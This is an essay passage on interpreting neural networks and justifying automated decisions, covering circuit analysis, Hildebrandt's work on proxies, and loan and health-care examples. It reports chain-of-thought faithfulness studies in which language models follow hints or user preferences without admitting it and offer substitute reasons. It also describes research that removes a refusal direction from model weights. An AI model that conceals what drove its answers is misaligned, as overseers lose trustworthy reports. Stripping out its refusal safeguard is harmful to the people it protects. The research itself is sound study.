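Posner and colleagues follow philosophers of science in calling the parts of a mechanism entities and its steps activities. In a network, the entities are units or groups of units, and the activities are the calculations by which one group affects another. To describe a mechanism, researchers must specify which parts carry which information, how later parts use it, and what the output would be if they altered one of the parts.

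Suppose a bank uses a very small network to flag loan applications whose records disagree. It receives two inputs, which are 1 if the bank's own file and the credit agency's file, respectively, list an existing loan. It should flag an application if exactly one of them does. Inside are three units, each either on (1) or off (0):

u1 is on if at least one file lists a loan

u2 is on if both files do

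u3 is also on if both files do

The network flags the application if its output, u1 − u2, is above ½. The third unit is left over from training and has zero weight in the output.

Researchers often begin with a probe, a simple model they fit to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Here, a probe fitted to u2 would predict perfectly whether both files list a loan. So would a probe fitted to u3, which the network does not use. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activity, but not that the network uses it.

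To find out whether the network uses it, researchers alter the activity, which is an intervention in the same sense as randomly assigning operations to patients. One common test, the interchange intervention, starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm, such as "flag if at least one file lists a loan, unless both do". It also needs a claim about where each step takes place, for example that u2 carries the answer to "do both files list a loan?"

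First we run the network on an application with a loan in one file only. Here u1 = 1, u2 = 0 and the output is 1, so the network flags the application. Next we run it on an application with a loan in both files and note that u2 = 1. We then repeat the first run, but set u2 to its value from the second run and leave u1 unchanged. The output is 1 − 1 = 0, and the flag disappears. This matches the hypothesis, which predicts that changing the answer to "both?" from no to yes should remove the flag.

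If we claim instead that u3 carries this answer and copy its value across, the output stays at 1 and the application keeps its flag. The prediction fails, so the claim is false. Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report the proportion of swaps in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

### Many mechanisms for one small network

This test can reject a false account, but it may accept several different accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively to check whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation.

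They called a part of a network that links inputs to outputs a circuit, and counted a circuit as perfect if it gave all the right answers after they removed everything else. A small change to the bank's network shows why there may be more than one. Suppose the output is now

u1 − 0.6 × u2 − 0.6 × u3

If both files list a loan, the output is −0.2, and there is no flag. If we remove u3, the output is 0.4, which is still below ½. The other cases do not change, so u1 and u2 form a perfect circuit. So do u1 and u3. Someone who found one of these circuits and stopped searching would think they had located the mechanism.

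In this case, swapping reveals the backup. We start from an application with a loan in both files and set u2 to 0. The hypothesis predicts a flag, but the output is 0.4, so there is still none. The claim passes every test only if it says that u2 and u3 together carry the answer. But for the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, more than one account remained after swapping.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained on exclusive or (XOR), the same task as the bank's network. They found 85 perfect circuits. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label its units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activity. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry out each one. They found 159 placements with perfect scores on the interchange test,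 including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 in networks with two units per layer to 910,000 in those with five, and none of the networks had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the real disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. Two placements of one algorithm may also be compatible, if one layer calculates an answer and the next passes it on. But two different algorithms both passed the test, and these are harder to reconcile.

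Exclusive or is also an unusually simple task, with only four possible inputs apart from noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to about four. This gives some hope for language models, which use their units for far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be smaller at that scale, but say that this still needs to be shown.

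They had limited the ways in which an algorithm could be matched to a network. Without such limits, the test can't show which algorithm a network uses, because Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. For example, a layer might simply copy the bank's two inputs without working out whether both files list a loan. A researcher who may use any formula to translate the layer's activity can still label (1, 1) as "both" and everything else as "not both". The formula then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect interchange scores even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

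Most researchers therefore restrict the mapping, usually to weighted sums of the units. This restriction makes the test harder to pass, but it is also an assumption about how networks store information. So although researchers can alter any part of a network, their causal tests still depend on assumptions, as causal inferences from hospital records do.

### Controls for explanations

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots of apparent brain activity. They had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, and wanted to show colleagues how easily this produces false results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem, since probes and several other popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes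 treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. An obvious control is to apply the same method to an untrained network, because an explanation that looks just as good there does not depend on what the trained network learned.

On this view, the two ways of knowing a network are less separate than they seem. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that probes and sparse autoencoders (programs that break a network's activity into a larger number of simpler features) are statistics, calculated from activity inside the network rather than from its outputs. These tools therefore need the same care over samples and errors as METR's horizons.

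*Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes stability guarantees for circuits, reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. A circuit for recognising dogs, for example, might depend on which photographs of dogs the researcher happened to choose.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that had learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers tested every possible set of hidden units in each network to find the smallest set that met a fixed standard for carrying the running answer. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Accuracy scores could not have revealed this difference, because all 30 networks were 100 per cent accurate.

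The researchers also studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The task was to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the right answer is Anna. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. GPT-2 small needed three heads to meet the standard. The other five needed two, and in each of them only one pair was sufficient.

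That partly answers Méloux and colleagues. Asking for the smallest sufficient set, and checking every pair, left a single candidate in each of five small but real language models. The result shows where the answer is carried but not which algorithm the heads carry out, and a different standard might pick out different heads. Close cases also take more experiments, because the number needed to decide whether a set meets the standard grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold. A set half as far away takes about four times as many.

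### Judging an explanation by its use

Another reply, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation does not have to be the only one if people can use it to predict or control what the network does. In a dispute they describe, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use and lead researchers to mistake it for the one the network ordinarily relies on. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that their method's explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network. Both can be right, because an explanation can help people predict and manipulate a network even if it misidentifies the pathway the network normally uses.

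In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now preferred problems where it could measure whether a method was useful. Such measurements make researchers less likely to be impressed by an explanation merely because it is elegant. They also let researchers compare a method fairly with simpler ones, including methods that don't use the network's internals.

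In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied chat models that refuse harmful requests. In each model they found a single direction, a particular pattern of activity across many units, that controlled refusal. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Bordt and colleagues cite this work as an example of a method designed to answer a specific question. The result does not explain how a model recognises a harmful request, but it still shows a company how easily someone with access to the weights could remove this safeguard.

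The usefulness standard applies Breiman's standard to the study of networks by judging explanations on how well they do on a test. Like Breiman's, it leaves open how they will do outside the test. A method that catches every known kind of cheating may miss a new kind, and its record on the known kinds cannot show whether it detects the cheating itself or something that happened to accompany it.

Usefulness also depends on the job. In the bank's original network, u3 is on whenever both files list a loan but has no effect on the output. An engineer can therefore use u3 to detect, without error, when both files list a loan, but she can't change the network's decisions by altering it. If a colleague later removes the unit to save memory, every decision will stay the same, but her monitor will stop working.

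## Causes, reasons and justifications of a decision

Engineers could know what every unit in the bank's network does and still not know whether the bank was entitled to refuse the loan. That depends on the lending rules, which can't be found in the network's weights.

A cause of a decision is anything that would have changed the decision if it had been different. A reason is a consideration that someone takes to count in favour of the decision. A justification consists of reasons that make the decision permissible under the norms that govern it, whatever caused it. Suppose a loan officer, rather than software, refuses the woman her 10,000 euros. He is tired and would have approved her application in the morning, so his tiredness is a cause, but he would never offer it as a reason to refuse her. His reason is that his bonus depends on keeping defaults low, but this doesn't justify the refusal.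 The refusal might be justified if her repayments would exceed 40 per cent of her income and a lawful lending policy rules out such loans.

### The judge's breakfast

Hildebrandt imagines that a judge convicts her of murder and explains the verdict with a story about a failed marriage, a bad breakfast and being tired of listening to defendants like her. If the story were true, it would explain the verdict but not justify it. Hildebrandt says she would not be worried, because a court of appeal will overturn the conviction unless the judge also finds legally valid reasons for it.

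Her argument about machines has the same structure:

1. An account of a model's workings gives the causes of its output.
2. Only reasons drawn from the norms that apply to a decision can justify it.
3. A cause of a decision does not count as such a reason merely because it is a cause.

An account of a model's workings therefore cannot justify a decision on its own. This is clearest for public authorities, which may act only within their legal powers and must justify what they do. A bank has more freedom, but Hildebrandt points out that it cannot decide arbitrarily either, because it must respect duties such as reasonableness and the ban on certain kinds of discrimination.

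In the slides for her 2022 talk, Hildebrandt wrote that an explanation of an automated decision helps people contest it on grounds of fact. If a bank reveals that three addresses in two years raised an applicant's score, the applicant can reply that two of them are the same flat with the street name spelled differently. Hildebrandt's article opens with a case from criminal trials. Early DNA databases held samples mainly from white Americans, which led to mistaken matches for African Americans. Defendants could challenge these matches in court, and the challenges brought population genetics into a field that had relied on molecular genetics.

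Some causes also matter because a norm forbids them. If the judge's story revealed a prejudice against the defendant, the defendant could ask for another judge, even if the written judgment was sound. An account of causes can therefore show that a decision was unlawful, but not, by itself, that it was lawful.

### When a reason is also a cause

Hildebrandt's first premise seems to fail for a program written to apply a norm. Suppose the bank's software contains the rule that repayments may not exceed 40 per cent of income. The applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, already repays 700 and would repay another 150. The program calculates

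(700 + 150)/2,000 = 0.425

and refuses her because 0.425 is more than 0.40. A record of these steps gives the cause of the refusal, since a result of 0.39 would have led to a loan. It also gives the reason that the bank would offer in its defence. Here an account of the workings does much more than supply facts for a complaint.

Suppose the regulator had banned this rule a month earlier and nobody had updated the software. The program would carry out the same steps and produce the same record, but the refusal would not be justified. The record also cannot show that the 700 euros are hers and not her former husband's. So the conclusion still holds, although the contrast between causes and reasons is too sharp. The same fact can be both a cause and a reason, and somebody still has to show that the rule is valid, that it applies to this case and that the entries are true.

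A learned model makes this harder, even if the bank trains it only on decisions that followed the rule. The model might reproduce nearly all of them by using something that usually accompanies high repayments, such as the number of credit cards. Its decisions would then mostly agree with the rule, but the rule's condition would not have caused them.

### The charge of a double standard

Many people would object that human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out and rejects the argument, which has two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a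 mistake to want the systems to be more transparent.

Psychological research gives the diagnosis some support. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Emma Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think people object to unexplained algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hildebrandt replies that this comparison is irrelevant, because a judge has to justify her verdict with legally valid reasons, which limit what she may decide. Nobody asks her to explain how her brain works, and such an explanation would not justify the verdict anyway. On this view, an automated decision needs reasons of the same kind, so the same standard of justification applies to both.

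This is a good answer where decision-makers have to give reasons, as courts and public authorities do. It is less complete for recruiters, who often reject people without saying why. Hildebrandt can say that a rejection must still be lawful, but an applicant who is given no reasons may be as unable to check this when a person decides as when a program does.

The second premise of the argument Hill sets out is also weak. Even if a judge and a model are equally opaque, the model is much easier to test. A bank can rerun its model with one entry changed, but nobody can repeat a trial to see whether the judge would have ruled differently after eating. A bank may also apply one model to every applicant, so that a single fault affects all of them, whereas different loan officers make different mistakes. Either difference could justify asking for more information about the model. Günther and Kasirzadeh,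 in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in certain situations.

### Proven accuracy in medicine

Medicine offers a strong case for valuing proven results above explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. But explanations have misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants were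 getting cancer and dying more often than the control group.

A doctor's judgment is often opaque too. Patients differ from the people in clinical trials, and a doctor who adjusts a treatment for someone's age and other illnesses may be unable to say exactly what led her to do so. If a hospital chooses a readable system over a more accurate opaque one, it will miss some diseases it could have found. On this argument, patients need evidence that a system works for a specific task, from tests in several hospitals and trials against existing practice.

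The argument is persuasive and compatible with Hildebrandt's. A doctor can justify prescribing lithium without knowing how it works by pointing to trials, because the norms of medicine accept good evidence of benefit as a reason for treatment. The same kind of evidence could justify relying on an opaque scanner. In both cases, explaining how the drug or scanner works would add little to the justification.

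The argument is harder to extend to the bank. The patient and her doctor both want the patient to recover, so a more accurate diagnosis usually serves both. The borrower wants a loan that the bank may profit from refusing, and an accurate forecast does not show that the bank treated her fairly. Medicine has such conflicts too, as when a hospital has one free bed and two patients who need it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who uses such a system as one source of evidence can still give reasons for her decisions.

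### Reasons that language models write

Language models complicate the distinction because they can produce reasons in ordinary prose. Many write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer.

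In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce long chains of thought. As Richard Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that the answer is C. If a model switched to C when the hint was there, the hint had presumably changed its answer, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged this. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

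Both models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a small difference between two models means little.

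A person who receives a decision often sees only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. In Young's keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-8B, a small model. When the hint had driven the answer, the full output acknowledged it in over 90 per cent of cases and the final answer in only 24 to 41 per cent. The model's reasoning also often discussed hints that had made no difference, so we can't infer that a consideration affected the answer just because a model mentions it.

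### The newest measurement

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including much larger models from 2026 such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each model responded to a scenario, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and saw cues about what the user would prefer, such as that the user was liberal or conservative. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in a document the model received through a software tool. Some plainly summarized the user's views, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

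Earlier studies usually checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Gema and colleagues set a stricter condition, which was that the reasoning had to state an intention to adapt the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and R is the share of those whose reasoning records this intention, then

share that follow it without saying so = F × (1 − R)

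For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those do not record the intention, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 models recorded the intention less often when the preference came from a document than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. This matters for a bank because a model that assesses loans would get much of its information from documents in the applicant's file.

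The test shows less about causes than the hint experiments do. Each scenario came with two opposed preferences, so a model that ignored the preference and took a side anyway would often agree with it by chance. In those cases, there would be no intention for the model to record. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model had not taken a side without the hint, but some coincidences probably remain. If preferences in documents influenced the answers less, more of the matching answers would be coincidences, which could account for part of the gap. The absolute rates are also uncertain, since a second automated judge gave higher ones for every model.

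### Asking a model why

We can also ask a model for its reason afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included Einstein in that list. The researchers then inserted a sentence giving a reason to leave him out into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. The table gives averages over 50 such lists.

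| | Kept the item despite an extreme reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Kept the item despite a mild reason | Admitted the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

The inserted sentences clearly influenced the lists, since without them the models had included the expected item more than 99 per cent of the time. But the models seldom admitted the extreme reasons. These admission rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues report asking the final question after every altered run, including runs where the model had kept the item and had nothing to admit. If we count only the lists that left the item out, DeepSeek-R1 may have admitted the mild reasons up to 63 per cent of the time, but the extreme reasons still only about 7 per cent of the time.

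One common substitute explanation was that the list gave priority to scientists who did their main work in the 20th century. This did not cause Einstein's omission, and it does not justify it either, because he published his most famous work between 1905 and 1915.

### Testing a stated reason

A reason offered as a cause can be checked like the bank's claim about the three addresses, by changing what it mentions and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program that picks a random number. The program multiplies a random fraction by a value called "max", rounds down, and adds a value called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the results run from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed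 the values "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The names had therefore caused the error, although they don't affect the arithmetic and could not justify the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. It may therefore be more useful to ask a model whether a specific change would matter than to ask why it gave an answer, though anyone with access to the model can make the change and observe the result.

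Suppose the bank uses a language model, and the model writes that it refused the applicant because her repayments would take up too much of her income. The engineers halve her repayments and the model still refuses, but when they change her postcode it approves the loan, so her repayments were not the cause. If they would take up 30 per cent of her income and the bank's policy allows 40, they do not justify the refusal either. The model's explanation is plausible only because high repayments are often a good reason to refuse a loan.

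If her repayments would have come to 42.5 per cent, the sentence would state a valid reason that had no effect on the decision. The bank would be like a judge who convicted because of a bad breakfast and then wrote a sound judgment. On Hildebrandt's view, the refusal might stand unless using the postcode was itself unlawful. But she also describes legal reasons as limiting what a court can decide, and reasons that a model adds after it has decided do not limit its decision. To find out whether the model's reasons limit its decisions, the bank has to vary the facts they mention across many applications and see whether the decisions change. This is a test of what causes the decisions. A cause cannot justify a refusal, but the bank needs to know about causes before it can rely on the reasons its model writes.

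## Proxies and interpretation: Hildebrandt's alternative to explanation

Before the bank had a model, someone had to decide that three missed payments in a year would count as a default. The engineers cannot find out whether that decision was sensible by rerunning the model. Hildebrandt therefore wants to focus less on a model's inner workings and more on its designers' choices, mainly their choice of proxies, or measurable stand-ins.

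### What counts as a cup

Hildebrandt starts with someone who wants to count the cups in a building and must decide whether to include espresso glasses and cups that people use for soup. Suppose the building has 60 ceramic coffee cups, 15 espresso glasses and 30 ceramic soup cups, and people also drink coffee from 10 of the soup cups. A caterer who wants to know how many people can have coffee at once should count 85. A manager who wants to insure the ceramics should count 90. Which number is right depends on the purpose of the count, so counting again would not settle it.

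Hildebrandt concludes that quantification requires prior qualification, meaning that someone must decide which things qualify before anyone can count them. She takes this from Callon and Law's *On Qualculation, Agency and Otherness* (2003), which describes calculation as a three-step process. People first sort things and bring them together in one space, such as a spreadsheet, a supermarket shelf or a court of law. They then relate these things to one another, and finally extract a result, such as a sum, a ranking or a verdict.

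Callon and Law use this description to blur the line between calculation and judgement. For them, a court weighing evidence and a clerk adding up a column are doing the same kind of thing, and they borrow the word "qualculation" for both. Hildebrandt wants to keep judgement and calculation apart, so their account only partly supports hers. But her argument about proxies depends only on the first step, which she and they both accept.

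### The proxies in a learning system

The bank's model contains at least five kinds of proxy.

| | What the bank uses | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 finished loans | Future applicants |
| Label | Three missed payments in a year | Failure to repay |
| Variable | Number of recent addresses | An unsettled life |
| Target | Chance of a default | The risk of lending to someone |
| Task | Making the average error small | Lending well |

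Each can go wrong separately. The target, for instance, doesn't measure how much the bank would lose in a default. If a borrower has pledged a valuable car, the bank may lose nothing when she stops paying, even though her default was likely.

In the slides from her 2022 talk, Hildebrandt also lists income as a proxy for well-being, collections of legal texts as a proxy for the law in force, and the task of classifying legal texts as a proxy for finding the documents a lawyer needs. A variable can also stand for something its users did not intend. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are not relevant to strokes but are signs that someone uses a lot of health care.

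The people who label data often disagree. Suppose three radiologists examine 100 X-rays, and in each one two see a tumour and the third does not. If the engineers label each image by majority vote, the data will record 100 tumours. A model that finds a tumour in every image will then score 100 per cent, even if biopsies later show that the third radiologist was right about 30 of them. Hildebrandt warns that such techniques smooth out disagreement that may have been important. Testing the model on more held-out images labelled by the same vote would not reveal the problem, so someone has to check the labels against independent evidence, such as biopsies.

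Hildebrandt accepts that no proxy is identical with what it stands for. Designers usually choose one because the data are available, cheap and easy to calculate with. She objects that they often make these choices out of sight, sometimes without asking anyone who knows the field.

### Mistaking the measure for the thing

Hildebrandt's more philosophical objection is to what she calls the inversion of the proxy relation. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) argues that behaviourist psychology treats small units of observable behaviour as what is real. On this view, "appetite" is an imprecise word for saliva, and "consent" is an imprecise word for ticking a box. She thinks behaviourists confuse the claim that we have access only to what we can observe with the much stronger claim that nothing else exists or matters. She considers this inversion central to the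 *Methodenstreit* and believes that machine learning has inherited it.

In her slides, Hildebrandt applies the charge to fairness. People who build a fair model first choose a distribution in the data as a proxy for fairness, because the concept is too vague to calculate with. They may then start to regard the distribution as the real thing and the word "fairness" as a loose way of referring to it.

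A small example shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose 80 of 100 men who apply for loans would repay, and 60 of 100 women. A bank that could identify these reliable borrowers perfectly might lend to 60 from each group, so that the approval rates are equal, but it would then refuse a quarter of the reliable men. If it lent to all reliable borrowers instead, the approval rates would be 80 per cent for men and 60 per cent for women. Each policy is fair by one measure and unfair by the other. To choose between them, the bank has to ask which is fairer, and this question makes no sense if fairness is just another name for one of the measures. Hildebrandt adds that fairness can mean being heard and taken into account, which neither measure covers.

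It is less clear how many people believe in the inversion. Hildebrandt concedes that those who build recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, probably know that clicks are only proxies for what people want, but she thinks they have a financial interest in not saying so. A company that pays its engineers for clicks will get a system optimized for clicks, whatever the engineers believe. Precise measures also have an advantage, because an outsider can check an approval rate more easily than a loan officer's vague sense of what is fair, which can hide a prejudice.

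Proxies can also change what they measure. Hildebrandt cites the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of a principle from the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's example was academics, who will change how they publish if they know that managers count their publications. If borrowers learned that the bank counts addresses, some would stop registering their moves. A recommender system also shapes its own training data, because it shows people more of what they clicked and then treats the resulting clicks as evidence of what they like.

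### Cost as a proxy for need

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and their predicted costs were lower. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

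An invented example shows why ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault. Suppose good care costs 2,000 dollars a year for each chronic illness. Half the patients have good access to care and receive all of it. The other half have poor access, and the hospital spends only 1,400 dollars per illness on them. Model A uses the number of illnesses and last year's bills, so it can predict the cost exactly. Model B uses only the number of illnesses and predicts the average, 1,700 dollars for each. The figures for a patient with four illnesses are as follows.

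| | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the care they need | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Actual cost | 8,000 | 5,600 |
| Model A's prediction | 8,000 | 5,600 |
| Model B's prediction | 6,800 | 6,800 |

On held-out patients, A makes no errors, while B is wrong by 1,200 dollars for both of these patients, so the engineers would choose A. But if the hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost of at least 6,000 dollars, A will select a patient with three illnesses and good access, and pass over one with four illnesses and poor access. B would correctly select the second patient and not the first.

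We can also measure the error against need instead of cost. For patients with four illnesses, the average squared errors are

A: ½ × 0² + ½ × 2,400² = 2,880,000

B: ½ × 1,200² + ½ × 1,200² = 1,440,000

Last year's bills removed all the error about cost and doubled the squared error about need. Greater accuracy made the fault worse.

Zanger-Tishler et al. (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare models with and without an extra variable in general terms. If Y is what one really wants to know and p is a prediction fitted to a proxy for it, then

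average of (p − Y)² = average of Y² + average of p² − 2 × average of pY

The first term on the right is the same for both models, so an extra variable does harm when it increases the average of p² by more than twice the increase in the average of pY. The average of pY measures how well the predictions track the truth. In the example, the bills make the predictions more spread out but do not help them track need.

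A feature attribution would not have exposed the fault either. For the patient with four illnesses and poor access to care, it might show that her low bills reduced the prediction by 1,200 dollars compared with other patients who have four illnesses. This is true of model A, but it would be equally true if her bills were low because her illnesses were mild, in which case the lower score would be appropriate. A suspicious reader might take the number as a hint, but would need to know about the patient's access to care to interpret it.

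This case supports Hildebrandt's advice to look at the target before looking inside the model. Asking what the score predicted would have given anyone a reason to worry, but it took more measurement to confirm the problem and show how serious it was. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which are also proxies for need, though better ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a corrected algorithm, and that they warned they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

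### Winks, twitches and explication

Hildebrandt calls making a design choice understandable "explication", a term she takes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Geertz built on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a person's eyelid contracting. A thin description reports the muscle's movement, which is the same in a twitch and a wink. A thick description reports what the movement meant, such as a flirtation, a shared secret or a parody of somebody else's wink. We can give a thick description only if we know the situation and the customs of the people involved.

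Geertz argued against anthropologists of his time who hoped to write down the rules of a culture, such as those for ordering a drink, so completely that anyone who followed them could pass for a native. He called this explaining a culture. Explicating a culture, by contrast, means constructing a reading of what people are doing, including in situations that the participants themselves interpret in different ways.

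Hildebrandt extends this from customs to design choices. Suppose the bank tells the woman whose loan it refused that it counts three missed payments as a default because its collections department takes over at that point, and that it has never checked how many of these borrowers later repaid everything. This explicates the label without mathematics and gives her something to dispute, since she may think that people who repay late should not count against her. Hildebrandt wants people in her position to have a say in such definitions rather than only be told about them afterwards.

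### Predicting emoji

Explication can also begin from a model's mistakes. In *The Thick Machine*, Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022) adapted Ryle's example of the wink into an experiment with Facebook data. A "haha" reaction can express amusement, sarcasm or despair. They collected cases in which a user had both commented on a post by a Danish Facebook page and chosen one of five reactions to it: love, haha, wow, sad or angry. They kept 35,000 cases of each reaction, 175,000 in all, and trained a neural network on four-fifths of them to predict the reaction from the words of the comment.

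The network predicted 51 per cent of the remaining cases correctly, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The human players were researchers in the same laboratory, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users. They played on a home-made arcade machine with a crude green-on-black screen, meant to deny them context the network also lacked. Over five days they made 188 predictions and got 52 per cent right.

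Munk and colleagues also compared the players' mistakes with the network's. Both answered "angry" for 22 per cent of the sad reactions and almost never confused love with anger. Their answers also differed. The players recognised 82 per cent of the love reactions but chose "love" far too often, probably because it is much more common on Facebook than in the balanced data.

With only 188 predictions, the players' true accuracy could easily be anywhere between about 45 and 59 per cent, so the near tie is weak evidence that people and network are equally good. The players and the network may also have made mistakes on different comments. But the researchers were more interested in the network's failures than in how well it could imitate Danish Facebook users. They found that the easily predicted reactions tended to come from unambiguous situations, and proposed to use the failures to find the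 ambiguous ones, where an anthropologist has something to interpret. Hildebrandt takes this as a model for other uses. In fraud detection, for example, an unusual case would be a reason to find out what the person was doing before deciding whether to suspect them.

### Whether a failure means anything

A prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to a comment's meaning. This network ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "not sad, just angry" from "not angry, just sad", although neither phrase is ambiguous. A user may also have pressed the wrong button. A correct prediction does not guarantee that a comment is clear, either. If the network either identified the right answer or picked one at random, an accuracy of 51 per cent would mean that it picked at random for about 61 per cent of the comments and was right on a fifth of those, so about a quarter of its correct answers would be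 due to chance.

There are also too many failures for them to be much of a guide. The held-out fifth contained 35,000 comments, and the network got roughly 17,000 of them wrong. An anthropologist who spent five minutes on each would need more than eight months of full-time work. It would help to train several different models, including some that use word order, and keep only the comments that all of them get wrong. Several people could then interpret each comment independently. If they gave different but defensible readings, that would be better evidence of ambiguity than the network's failure.

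Lending presents a further obstacle because the bank does not know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out which refusals were mistakes, it would have to lend to some of the people it now refuses.

Slowness is a serious objection to interpreting individual cases, but much less so to explicating a design. The bank chooses its definition of default once and applies it to everybody, so a few days spent justifying and discussing it could serve thousands of applicants. Hildebrandt's proposal is most practical for design choices like this. For single cases, it needs a way to decide which ones deserve the time.

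### What measurement theory already asks

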